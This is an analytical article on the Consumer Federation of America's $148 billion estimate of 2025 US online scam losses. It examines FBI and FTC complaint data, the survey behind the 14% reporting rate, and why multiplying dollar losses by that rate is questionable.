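# The Consumer Federation of America's 2026 estimate of online scam losses

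## What the report says and where it came from

*The Scam Economy* (2026) is a report by the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer groups. It estimates that people in the United States lost $148.2 billion to online scams and other online crime in 2025, up 25.8% from 2024. Victims reported only $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI. CFA assumed that most victims never report, so it multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 to account for them. The same multiplier gives an estimate for every state, including about $1.4 billion for Wisconsin.

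### CFA and its two editions

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) dates from 1968. Nearly 200 non-profit consumer organizations take part in it and govern it through its board, according to *About CFA*. It does research and uses the findings as a basis for the positions it takes before Congress, the White House, regulators, state legislatures and the courts. It also campaigns actively on scams. It has sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over scam advertisements, and in December 2026 it led a coalition that filed comments on a proposed federal rule about impersonation scams on digital platforms. The people who chose the estimate's assumptions therefore also had a use for the result. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to look at the assumptions closely.

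The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) published the first edition, also titled *The Scam Economy*, in March 2026. It used complaints to the FBI for 2024, and CFA scaled up the $16.6 billion in losses reported that year to $119 billion. The first edition is the full document, with an explanation of the method, estimates for each state, comparisons with other studies and a list of demands on online platforms and federal agencies. CFA called the $119 billion a floor and thought the real cost was probably much higher.

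CFA announced that edition on March 11 in Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Estimated to Lose $119 Billion Annually to Online Scams* (2026), a press release that also carried endorsements from politicians who were promoting bills. CFA's total covers every kind of online crime in the FBI's figures, including hijacked business email and ransomware (software that locks a computer until the owner pays), whether or not social media was involved. But Senator Ruben Gallego, sponsor of a bill on scam advertising called the SCAM Act, attributed the losses to social media alone, describing it as a hunting ground where scammers take nearly $119 billion a year.

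The update of July 28, 2026 is much shorter. CFA kept the method, used the FBI's new figures for 2025 and added a calculation of losses per household. It also included a figure for artificial intelligence for the first time, because the FBI had begun to track complaints that mention it. The accompanying press release, Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), gives AI much more prominence than it had in March. Senator Mark Kelly used the occasion to argue for a bill that would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine.

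| | March 2026 edition | July 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the losses | 2024 | 2025 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | $20.877 billion |
| CFA's estimate, all online scams and crimes | $119 billion | $148.2 billion |
| CFA's estimate, scams only | $97.9 billion | $125.6 billion |
| Wisconsin, reported | $169.9 million | $194.2 million |
| Wisconsin, CFA's estimate | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
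| Wisconsin, estimate per resident | $204 | $230 |
| Wisconsin, estimate per household | not calculated | $543 |

On its web page for the report, CFA gives $148 billion as the cost of "online scams", but that total also includes crimes such as data breaches and ransomware. The figure for scams in the ordinary sense is $125.6 billion, which is in the "scams only" row and easy to overlook.

### The Wisconsin story

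On July 29, one day after the update, the reporter Judith Ruiz-Branch covered it for Wisconsin News Connection, part of the Public News Service network. In "Consumer report: Wisconsin scam losses soar amid AI growth" (Public News Service, 2026), she reported that Wisconsin residents lost an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, nearly 15% more than the year before, and that the average household lost more than $500. Local stations picked up the story, including the Wisconsin public radio station WXPR, where Burton reran it on August 4 (*Consumer report*, 2026).

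Most of the rest came from an interview with Ben Winters, CFA's director of AI and privacy, who also wrote the forewords to both editions. Winters told Ruiz-Branch that the lack of AI regulation is a big help to scammers, and that the usual tips for spotting a scam are out of date because AI-generated content is getting harder to detect. Winters instead advised people to pause when someone wants money quickly, hang up, and wait before answering a message, which would have been equally good advice before AI. Winters also pointed to causes that have little to do with AI, saying that there is too little enforcement, that Meta's platforms remain major sources of scams, and that the Trump administration's cuts to the funding and staff of consumer and financial protection agencies have contributed to the sharp rise in losses.

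The headline pairs the losses with AI, but the story contains no figure for losses that involve AI, in Wisconsin or anywhere else. The story also mixes an estimate with a figure based on reported losses, and listeners would have had no way to tell which was which. The $1.4 billion is an estimate, about seven times what Wisconsin residents reported. The average of more than $38,000 per incident for older adults nationwide comes directly from complaints to the FBI, without scaling.

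Public News Service had also covered the March edition with separate versions for several states. *Texans lose billions to online scammers* (Ross, 2026) put Texas losses at almost $10 billion a year. The figure for California was more than $18 billion, and Potter, a producer at the network's California bureau, told listeners that only about 14% of cybercrimes are reported. The CBS News headline *New Yorkers lost about $6.5 billion to fraud schemes in 2025* gives the wrong year, because the $6.5 billion came from 2024 complaints.

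### The terms

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) opened in May 2000. It collects reports of online crime from the public and businesses through a website, passes some to police forces for possible investigation, and publishes yearly totals. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), analysts review complaints where appropriate, assign each one a single crime type and adjust the loss. Where possible, they convert foreign currencies to dollars and remove duplicates. A **reported loss** is the money that people or businesses told IC3 they had lost, after those adjustments.

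IC3 uses the term **cyber-enabled fraud** for deception carried out online to take money, data or goods. It is the closest match to what most people call online scams, and it made up almost 85% of reported losses in 2025.

CFA uses the term **estimated true loss** for reported losses multiplied by 7.1. The result includes an estimate of unreported losses, which nobody has counted.

A **reporting rate** is the share of victims who report to an authority, or the share of the money lost that they report. The **multiplier** is one divided by the reporting rate. CFA took its rate from a 2017 survey on fraud by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which about 14% of victims had reported to the police. This gives a multiplier of 7.14, which CFA rounds to 7.1.

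The share of victims who report a scam and the share of losses that gets reported can differ widely. Suppose ten people fall for scams, nine losing $1,000 each and the tenth $91,000, and only the tenth goes to the police. The reporting rate is then 10% of victims but 91% of the money. Multiplying the reported $91,000 by ten would give $910,000, when the ten people together lost $100,000. If only one of the people who lost $1,000 reports, the same multiplication gives $10,000, a tenth of the right answer. CFA applies its 14% reporting rate for victims to money, and it acknowledges and defends this choice in the March edition.

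### How the main scams take money

Investment scams cost victims more than any other type, and most of that money goes into fake cryptocurrency schemes. The scammer makes contact through social media, a dating site or a text supposedly sent to the wrong number, and spends time building trust before bringing up investing. The victim then opens an account at a genuine exchange, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a trading platform that the scammer controls, according to the FBI's *Investment Fraud*. The platform displays large profits. Early on, the scammer often lets the victim withdraw some money, which makes the platform look real and encourages bigger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw everything, the scammer freezes the account and demands "taxes" or "fees". Some victims pay more at this stage than they had already put in, and they get none of it back.

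**Business email compromise** targets payments that somebody was going to make anyway. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, scammers usually take over a genuine business email account, by trickery or hacking, and use it to cause an unauthorized transfer. Others only imitate the account. The victim, usually a company, believes it is paying a supplier or following a colleague's instructions.

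In a **tech support scam**, a scammer poses as technical or customer support in a phone call or pop-up message, then talks the victim into paying or giving remote access to a computer.

A **romance scam** starts with a relationship that the victim believes is real. Once the victim is attached, the scammer asks for money, valuables, or personal and financial details, and sometimes uses the victim to launder money from other crimes. IC3 files these scams under "confidence/romance", a wider category that also covers scammers who pose as friends or relatives, such as a caller who pretends to be a grandchild in trouble.

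These types overlap. A scam that begins on a dating site may end on a fake trading platform, but IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so the loss is counted as either romance or investment. Not all of the money moves online. The FBI (2026) warned in June that several kinds of scammers, including those running cryptocurrency investment schemes, were using couriers to collect cash from victims in person.

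### From complaints to households

CFA multiplies the $20.877 billion in reported losses by 7.1 to get its national estimate of $148.2 billion. For a state, it applies the same multiplier to the losses reported by people who gave that state in their complaint. Wisconsin's reported losses were $194,227,722, which gives an estimate of $1.379 billion, or $543 for each of the state's 2,535,198 households. The news story rounded the state total to $1.4 billion.

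CFA's press release gives national losses of $148.2 billion and $1,009 per household in the same sentence, but $148.2 billion divided by the number of US households is about $1,117. The figures don't match because CFA based the $1,009 on the sum of its state estimates, which is only $134.0 billion. The state figures omit about a tenth of reported losses.

Some of the estimated losses fell on businesses, not households. CFA said in its March press release that the estimate covers direct losses to individuals, but IC3 also takes complaints from companies. The FBI lists business email compromise as the second most costly crime type in 2025, at $3.0 billion before any multiplication. A per-household average counts those business losses as if households had borne them.

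### What remains to be settled

Five days before CFA's update appeared, the polling company Gallup and a group called Stop Scams Alliance published a survey-based estimate of about $68 billion in losses for the same year, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). That is less than half of CFA's total. Some of the difference may come from what each estimate counts, and some from how each accounts for people who never report being scammed.

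Losses also may not be rising, or at least not by a quarter in a year. CFA used the same reporting rate for 2024 and 2025, so its estimate grew by the same percentage as reported losses. Reported losses can rise because scammers are taking more money or because a larger share of victims has started to report, and a fixed multiplier cannot separate the two.

AI's role in the losses is the hardest part to pin down. The $148.2 billion total already includes $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, about 4% of it, although CFA's press release describes this as "another $6.3 billion". The figure comes from complaints that IC3 labelled as AI-related, which means only that they refer to artificial intelligence somewhere. It would therefore leave out a victim who never realized that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and could well include someone who lost money to a fake investment in an AI company,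 even if the scammer had used no AI.

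## Losses reported to the FBI and the FTC

CFA's estimate multiplies the $20.877 billion that victims reported to IC3, so any error in that figure is multiplied too. Filing a complaint is voluntary, and IC3 set out to help police find criminals, not to measure crime. Its figures are still the most detailed record of online fraud in the United States, though they are much more useful for some questions than for others.

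### How a complaint becomes a statistic

According to the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who thinks an online crime has affected them can file a complaint with IC3, including people in other countries, and one person can file for another. The form asks for contact details, the payments made, the total loss and whatever the victim knows about the scammer. Filers declare that their information is correct and can be fined or imprisoned for lying. But IC3 doesn't collect evidence or accept attachments, so the reported loss is initially the victim's own account.

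The form has no box for the type of scam. Victims describe what happened in an open text field, and analysts work out the crime type and the actual loss from that description, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The crime types that the FBI lists for 2025 add up to 768,452 complaints, about 240,000 fewer than IC3 received, even though each complaint has one crime type. The losses for the listed types add up to $20.3 billion, only $0.6 billion less than the total. Most of the complaints outside the list therefore seem to involve little or no money, so the gap affects complaint counts more than loss estimates.

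Once a complaint has a crime type, IC3 can add a **descriptor**, a label for the tool or medium involved. The three descriptors in 2025 were cryptocurrency, AI, and crimes against children.

Victims cannot cancel a complaint and must file a new one to add information. One scam can therefore produce several complaints, so IC3's complaint counts can't be read as numbers of victims. Some losses may also be counted twice even after duplicates are removed, especially in recovery scams, in which a fake law firm or investigator charges a victim to recover stolen money. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, and the FBI warns that this figure may include losses from the original scams.

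Other rules lower the total. For ransomware, IC3 leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some companies don't report a loss amount. It also misses attacks that companies report directly to an FBI field office. The FBI acknowledges that these gaps make the 2025 figure of $32 million in ransomware losses far too low.

### The 2025 totals

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, almost 3,000 a day. Cyber-enabled fraud made up 45% of them (452,868 complaints) but 85% of the losses ($17.7 billion). This category differs slightly from the everyday meaning of "scam" because it includes extortion, where the criminal may threaten the victim without deceiving them. It also appears to leave out phishing and spoofing, in which criminals imitate a real company to get passwords or card details. Phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other type, but are not on the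 FBI's list of the five most common frauds.

The five costliest types of fraud were these (the averages and percentage changes come from dividing the FBI's figures):

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Change in complaints from 2024 | Change in losses from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | +52% | +32% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | +16% | +10% |
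| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | +33% | +46% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | $0.93 billion | $40,100 | +29% | +38% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $0.80 billion | $24,600 | +87% | +97% |

Together they account for a fifth of all complaints and three quarters of all reported losses. Investment scams alone account for 41% of the losses, while phishing complaints average about $1,100 each. The national total therefore depends heavily on whether a fairly small number of people with very large losses file complaints. Personal data breaches cost another $1.3 billion, more than romance scams, but the FBI doesn't class them as fraud.

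Complaints with the cryptocurrency descriptor had losses of $11.4 billion, more than half of the total. These complaints are also counted by crime type, with about $7.3 billion of the losses under investment scams, $1.2 billion under tech support scams, and some under most other types. Adding the cryptocurrency losses to the investment losses would therefore count the $7.3 billion twice. A complaint only has to mention cryptocurrency to get the descriptor, so some victims in the group may not have paid with it.

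According to the FBI, complaints from other countries account for almost $1.6 billion of the $20.877 billion. CFA multiplied that amount along with the rest, so about $11 billion of its estimate of Americans' losses comes from complaints filed by people abroad.

### Why the total rose by a quarter

Losses reported to IC3 grew about 26% in 2025. Roughly 70% of the growth came from additional complaints and 30% from a higher average loss per complaint. The number of complaints rose 17.3% from 859,532 in 2024, and the average loss rose 7.2%, from about $19,312 to $20,699 (1.173 × 1.072 ≈ 1.258). The 2024 average is the rounded total loss divided by the number of complaints. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, gives a slightly higher 2024 average of $19,372, which would put the increase at 6.8% and barely change the result.

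The official average is total losses divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reported that only about 256,000 of the 2024 complaints involved a loss. The article said that the average victim lost $19,372, but among people who lost money the average was about $65,000. The official average can therefore rise when a larger share of complaints involves a loss, even if no victim loses more than before.

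In 2024, losses rose 33% while complaints fell from about 880,000 to 859,532. Complaints fell because phishing complaints dropped by about 105,000; all others rose by about 15%. Phishing complaints rarely involve much money, so having fewer of them raised the average loss per complaint. In 2025 phishing complaints hardly changed and all others rose by about 23%, so the two years were more alike than they appear from the headline figures.

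Reported losses have grown fivefold since 2020, when they were $4.2 billion, and tripled since 2021, when they were $6.9 billion. Complaints grew by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, so nearly all of the growth in losses over that period came from a higher average loss per complaint, which almost quadrupled. A general increase in people's willingness to complain cannot explain much of that rise, though people with very large losses may have become more likely to file.

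In 2025, most of the increase in reported losses came from a rise in the number of complaints. Complaints can rise without an increase in crime if more victims learn about the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) or if filing gets easier, but there is little evidence that either happened.

On awareness, the FBI says in a brochure that police often direct victims to file with IC3. If more officers did so in 2025, complaints would have gone up, but the FBI gives no figures on how people came to file. Public education doesn't seem to have surged. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, runs a fraud campaign for older adults called Pass It On. The FTC (2025) reports distributing nearly 1.7 million leaflets and other items in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly below the campaign's yearly average, and more than 23.5 million since 2014.

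The FBI's own outreach presumably also led some people to file complaints. In Operation Level Up, agents contact people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. But complaints about investment scams rose by about 25,000, and the operation had been running since January 2024, so it can account for only a small part of the increase.

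The FBI's annual report mentions no change that made the complaint form simpler in 2025. Victims have a reason to file quickly, because an IC3 team can ask banks to freeze stolen money before the scammer moves it. In 2025 the team took on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. If more victims are learning about the team, those with the largest losses could be more likely to file. There is no evidence that this has happened, and 3,900 cases are only about 0.4% of a million complaints.

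Complaints about investment scams rose much faster than the losses, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Scammers could be reaching more people with less money to lose, or it could equally be that people with smaller losses, who used to keep quiet, have started to file. The complaints would look the same in either case, so these figures don't show that scams themselves grew by 17%.

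Some of the fastest growth was in complaints that have little to do with scams. Reports of threats of violence more than tripled, and reports of harassment and stalking rose 85%. This growth may mean that people have become more willing to report all sorts of trouble to IC3, but the evidence is weak, since phishing complaints stayed flat.

### Older victims

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint (approximate) |
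|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,000 |
| No age given | about 219,000 | about $4.1 billion | $19,000 |

The average loss rises with every age group. Older people tend to have more savings, so this doesn't show that they are easier to deceive. More than 12,000 people aged 60 and over lost more than $100,000 each.

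Sources differ slightly on how fast this group's losses are growing. The FBI reports a 37% rise in complaints and a 59% rise in losses. CFA puts the rise in losses at 61%, and AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, puts it at about 60%. These three loss figures are compatible, because a small difference in the 2024 base could account for the gap. The FBI's percentage implies losses of about $4.87 billion in 2024, and a base of $4.81 billion would make the rise 61%. The 59% figure is the one to use because the FBI has the unrounded data. Any account that gives 37% as the rise in losses has confused it with the rise in complaints.

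People aged 60 and over reported about $2.9 billion more in losses than in 2024, two thirds of the national increase. Most of that came from investment scams, where their reported losses nearly doubled from $1.83 billion to $3.52 billion. This rise made up about 40% of the national increase. Everyone else's reported losses, including those of people who gave no age, rose by only about 12%.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. First, giving an age is optional. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while complaints from all ages fell by a third. Scammers are unlikely to have changed their targets that drastically. A likelier explanation is that more people started giving their age, in which case part of the growth among older people comes from complaints that would previously have been counted under "no age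 given". Second, someone aged 60 or over may be filing for a business. Business email compromise accounts for $568 million of the group's losses, and some of that was company money.

### The FTC's separate count

The FTC keeps its own database of consumer complaints, the Consumer Sentinel Network. The agency told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it had counted 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. That is three times as many reports as IC3 received, but the total losses were lower.

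| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Fraud losses in the FTC's database |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | more than $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | more than $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion |

The FTC collects reports of fraud against consumers, whether or not it happened online. IC3's total also includes substantial business losses, especially from business email compromise. IC3 covers most phone scams too, because it says almost all telephone calls now use internet technology, so the difference between online and offline fraud matters less than it might seem.

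The FTC also relies much more than the FBI on other organizations. Nearly 180 sources contribute reports to its database, including other government agencies, companies and consumer groups. The FTC warns that the reports are unverified and are not a survey.

IC3 is one of the FTC's sources, so some losses appear in both totals. The FTC also sends reports to IC3. In 2024 it passed on almost 700 high-loss reports so that IC3's team could try to freeze the money. The two totals for 2025 add up to $36.8 billion, but that sum counts an unknown amount twice.

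The two series move together. The FTC (2026) reports that losses rose by about 25% in 2025 and fraud reports by about 15%, compared with 26% for losses and 17% for complaints at IC3. Losses reported to the FTC also rose 25% in 2024, although the number of reports was stable, because the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two databases share some complaints. The FTC also added 70 sources to its database in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), so reports could have risen without any increase in fraud. The FTC attributes the growth in losses since 2020 to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. That fits with IC3's rising average and suggests that very large losses have become more common, or at least more commonly reported.

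The FTC and IC3 figures differ more for particular kinds of scam. Losses to government impersonators rose about 17% in the FTC's data, from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, but nearly doubled in IC3's, from $406 million to $798 million. For tech support scams against older adults in 2024, the FTC recorded $159 million in losses and IC3 recorded $982 million. The two agencies probably sort similar cases into different categories, since it is very unlikely that victims of tech support scams avoid the FTC to that extent, especially when IC3 sends it data. Whatever the reason, losses to one kind of scam may rise sharply in one database and barely change in the other.

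The FBI's own categories can also change. When GAO asked for a count of scam complaints in 2023, the FBI counted about 589,000, with losses of $10.55 billion, according to Bagdoyan. Its 2025 report lists 452,868 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion. The number of complaints is almost a quarter lower, probably because the 2023 count included phishing, while losses are two thirds higher.

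Complaint records are most useful for patterns large enough to appear despite such differences. Investment scams caused the largest reported losses in both databases, at $8.6 billion for IC3 and $7.9 billion for the FTC. The total is also a reasonable minimum for the harm that people report, allowing for some duplicates and mistaken claims. But it doesn't measure unreported losses or how fast actual losses are growing.

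GAO recommended in April 2025 that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau produce a single government-wide estimate of scam losses, including unreported ones. The FBI disagreed, saying that making its own estimates would take resources away from disrupting criminal networks, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection role, such as the FTC, were better placed to make them.

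## How $20.9 billion became $148 billion

GAO wanted the government to estimate unreported losses. CFA made an estimate of its own, with a single division:

estimated true loss = reported loss ÷ reporting rate

For 2024, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) divided reported losses by 14%. For 2025, it multiplied them by the rounded figure of 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion; dividing by 14% would have given $149.1 billion. The rounding also explains why CFA's July update puts the increase at $30.3 billion, although its two published totals are only $29.2 billion apart. Applying the 7.1 multiplier to 2024 gives $117.9 billion, which is $30.3 billion less than the 2025 total.

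A difference of $1 billion hardly matters at this scale, but changing the 14% by one percentage point changes the 2025 estimate by roughly $10 billion.

### The survey behind the 14%

The rate comes from the Supplemental Fraud Survey, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the US Justice Department's statistics agency, ran once, in late 2017. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports the results. Interviewers asked adults already taking part in the government's regular crime survey about fraud in the previous 12 months, and about 51,200 of the 66,200 eligible people answered.

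BJS asked about seven kinds of fraud: products and services that never arrived or turned out to be a scam, fake charities, debts the victim didn't owe, prizes and grants, jobs, investments, and relationships (a false romance, or a stranger posing as a relative). It counted people as victims only if they lost money and didn't get it back. BJS left out attempted fraud, identity theft and all fraud against businesses.

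By that definition, about 3 million adults, or 1.25%, were victims. Two thirds had paid for bad or non-existent products and services. Half of victims lost $200 or less, the average loss was $1,090, and the total was a little over $3.2 billion. These are mostly small frauds, and many have little in common with the ones that dominate IC3's losses. About 320,000 people had trouble with clothing or accessories, nearly nine times as many as put money into a fake investment. Investment fraud cost the victims in the survey about $56 million, less than 2% of their total losses, compared with 41% of losses in IC3's 2025 figures.

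BJS had expected about 12% of respondents to qualify as victims, ten times the share it found, according to Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey*, a review that BJS commissioned from the research institute RTI International. They compared the survey with 14 other sources, whose fraud rates ranged from under 0.1% to 21%. Some of the gap arose because BJS used a stricter definition of fraud. It required that somebody had tricked or lied to the respondent, whereas an FTC survey, for example, counted people who had bought into a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. The BJS questions may also have been too narrow, or being asked in a crime survey may have discouraged people from mentioning a bad purchase. Langton and colleagues could not determine which.

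If BJS missed a lot of victims, its $3.2 billion total is too low. The 14% would be wrong only if the missing victims were more or less likely to go to the police than the victims it counted, and there is no way to tell from the survey.

The 14% is also subject to sampling error. Only a small number of the 51,200 respondents were fraud victims, so its 95% confidence interval is about 10.8% to 17.2%, based on the standard error Morgan gives. Putting those two rates into CFA's formula gives a range of $121 billion to $193 billion for 2025. CFA publishes its $148.2 billion estimate without a margin of error.

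### Fourteen percent of victims, almost half of the money

The bigger problem is that CFA uses the share of victims who report to scale up the dollar losses, which works only if people with large losses report at the same rate as people with small ones.

Suppose 90 people lose $500 each and 10 people lose $50,000 each, for a total of $545,000. If one in ten of the first group and half of the second go to the police, nine people report a total of $4,500 and five report a total of $250,000. These 14 people are 14% of the victims, the same reporting rate as in the BJS survey, but they lost 47% of the money. CFA's method would divide the reported $254,500 by 14% and estimate losses of about $1.8 million, more than three times the true total. The correct multiplier in this example is 2.1.

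The error is in the opposite direction if people with large losses are the ones who don't report them, perhaps out of shame. So it matters a lot which case is closer to reality.

In the BJS survey, victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, while those who didn't had lost $700. Morgan found the same pattern in every type of fraud with enough cases to compare. The 14% of victims who told the police had lost $1.457 billion of the $3.250 billion total, or 45%, which is very close to the invented example.

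| Type of fraud | Average loss | Share of victims who told police | Share of the money those victims had lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services | $880 | 10% | 41% |
| Charity | $70 | 9% | 13% |
| Phantom debt | $1,320 | 31% | 34% |
| Prize and grant | $430 | 17% | 44% |
| Relationship and trust | $3,610 | 37% | 71% |
| Employment | $850 | 13% | 23% |
| All types, including investment | $1,090 | 14% | 45% |

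(The last column comes from dividing the survey's dollar totals. The charity and employment rows rest on ten or fewer victims who told the police, so they are very rough.)

The gap is small for phantom debts, where losses vary less, and wide for products and services, where a few people lost thousands and most lost around $100. Relationship fraud is the type in which shame ought to keep victims quiet. Many never told the police, but their median loss was $40, compared with $4,210 for those who did.

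CFA's method fails when applied to the survey that supplied its reporting rate. Multiplying the $1.457 billion in losses that police knew about by CFA's multiplier of 7.1 gives $10.3 billion, but BJS put total losses at $3.2 billion.

The 45% is uncertain because a few large losses can change it substantially. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two groups of victims as independent, gives a range of about 27% to 62%. Even the bottom of that range is nearly double 14%. BJS also capped the largest losses in its data to protect people's identities. Since people who lost the most were more likely to go to the police, the cap probably makes the 45% a little too low.

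A rate of 45% means a multiplier of 2.2, which turns IC3's 2025 losses into about $47 billion. That shouldn't replace CFA's figure as the best estimate, because the survey fits IC3's data badly in other ways too. But the 45% rate comes from the same survey and the same question about the police, and using it lowers the estimate by two thirds.

### CFA's defence

CFA discloses the assumption. The main text of the March edition says that large losses may be more likely to be reported, but that CFA "nevertheless" applies the 14% to dollars. Appendix A says that no established national estimate reliably measures the difference between the two rates. That statement depends partly on the word "reliably", because the BJS dollar figures are national but have wide margins of error. CFA doesn't mention these figures, although they come from the survey it chose for its rigor.

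CFA defends its estimate mainly in Appendix B, where it argues that other estimates reach a similar figure. The evidence varies in quality.

The best evidence comes from Australia, because it concerns money. By CFA's account, the Australian consumer regulator found that its reporting site, Scamwatch, captures less than 13% of the country's scam losses, which implies a multiplier of about eight. This shows that a single official channel can miss most of the money. However, the comparison includes losses that victims reported to banks and payment companies, so Scamwatch may have missed them because people complained elsewhere, not because they told nobody. CFA says Canada's fraud center captures less than a fifth of losses, which implies a multiplier of about five. Applied to IC3's 2025 figures, that would give $104 billion. CFA also cites a British figure, that 15% of frauds are reported to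 the police or the national fraud line, but this is a share of incidents and so has the same weakness as the 14%.

CFA also cites a 2024 poll by IPX1031, a company that handles real estate exchanges. It found that 30% of adults said they had been scam victims in the past year, with an average loss of $1,600. Across 267 million adults, that is $128 billion, close to CFA's $119 billion for 2024. But BJS found that only 1.25% of adults were victims. Scams grew between 2017 and 2024, and the definitions differ, but these factors are far too small to explain a 24-fold gap. If IPX1031 is right, BJS missed nearly all the victims, and there is little reason to trust its findings on how often victims report scams. The $128 billion is far too high if BJS is right, so it is hard to see how both sources can support the same estimate.

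For older adults, CFA cites AARP's figure of $28.3 billion a year and the $27 billion in suspicious activity that banks flagged to the Treasury between June 2022 and June 2023. Both are several times what older people reported to IC3. But AARP's figure covers all financial exploitation of older people, much of it offline, as CFA acknowledges, and the bank figure covers suspicious activity rather than confirmed losses. Both are good evidence that IC3 misses a lot of money, but they don't help much in choosing between a multiplier of three and one of seven.

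CFA's remaining American evidence includes an FTC estimate that consumers lost $137.4 billion to fraud in 2022, when they reported losing $9 billion. CFA lists this as a reporting rate of "~7%". The FTC has no count of unreported losses either. It also calculates its totals by dividing reported losses by an assumed reporting rate, so the 7% seems to be an assumption rather than a finding.

### Applying a survey of individuals to IC3

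CFA prefers the BJS rate partly because BJS asked about reporting to law enforcement, and IC3 is part of the FBI. But as Morgan explains in a note, BJS asked about IC3 separately from the police and grouped those answers with the ones for federal consumer agencies such as the FTC. The 14% is therefore the share of victims who went to the police, usually a local force, and does not measure how many filed with IC3.

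The survey does contain a much lower rate for IC3. Langton and colleagues found that only 1.9% of victims, about 58,000 people, said they had complained to IC3. Using that rate would multiply the $20.9 billion by 53 and put losses for 2025 at $1.1 trillion.

That figure isn't believable, and the survey's count of IC3 complaints gives a reason to doubt the 1.9%. IC3 recorded about 230,000 complaints in 2017 of the kinds BJS asked about, four times as many as the survey implies. Langton and colleagues suggest several explanations. IC3 takes complaints about attempted fraud, it can't always tell how many separate victims are behind its complaints, the definitions differ, and survey respondents make mistakes about whom they told. BJS may also have found too few victims.

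The 2017 complaint count allows another check on the multiplier. If one victim in seven complained to IC3, the 230,000 complaints would mean about 1.6 million victims, but BJS estimated 3 million. So the multiplier of 7.1 looks too small for counting victims, and would look even smaller if complaints about attempts were excluded. It was three times too large for estimating losses when applied to what victims had told the police. CFA's estimate contains both errors, which may partly cancel out, but no one has the data to show by how much.

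Business losses are a separate difficulty. Reported losses from business email compromise were $3.05 billion in 2025, which the CFA update raises to $21.6 billion. But BJS interviewed people at home about money they had lost personally, so its survey doesn't show how often companies report. A company that has just wired a six-figure sum to a thief has a strong reason to contact the FBI quickly, since IC3's team may be able to freeze the money, but it may also prefer that customers never hear about the theft.

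Investment scams account for $61.4 billion of the estimate, but BJS didn't publish a police reporting rate for investment fraud because ten or fewer people in its survey had lost money to it. The survey therefore has no usable reporting rate for investment scams or business email compromise, which together make up $83 billion, or 56%, of CFA's total.

The estimate also depends on which complaint database is used. In Appendix B, CFA divides the $2.4 billion that older adults reported to the FTC for 2024 by 14% and gets about $17 billion. The same age group reported about $4.8 billion to IC3, which gives $34 billion. CFA explains that IC3 covers more types of crime, but that is only part of the difference, because different people also report to the two agencies. For all ages in 2025, multiplying the FTC's $15.9 billion by 7.1 would give $113 billion instead of $148 billion. The 14% is a BJS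 figure for how often victims went to the police. BJS didn't measure how often they reported to the FTC or IC3, and the same rate can't be correct for both.

### Is the estimate a floor?

In the March edition, CFA calls its figure a floor, meaning the lowest estimate that credible reporting rates and cautious assumptions support, not the absolute minimum. The July update again calls the 14% reporting rate "the conservative choice" and supports this by citing several lower rates, each of which would raise the loss estimate.

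Donna Gregory, then head of IC3, told *The New York Times* in 2018 that IC3 hears from about 10% to 12% of victims. That would put 2025 losses at $174 billion to $209 billion. Gregory was well placed to guess, but CFA lists her percentage as a "quoted estimate" and gives no calculation for it.

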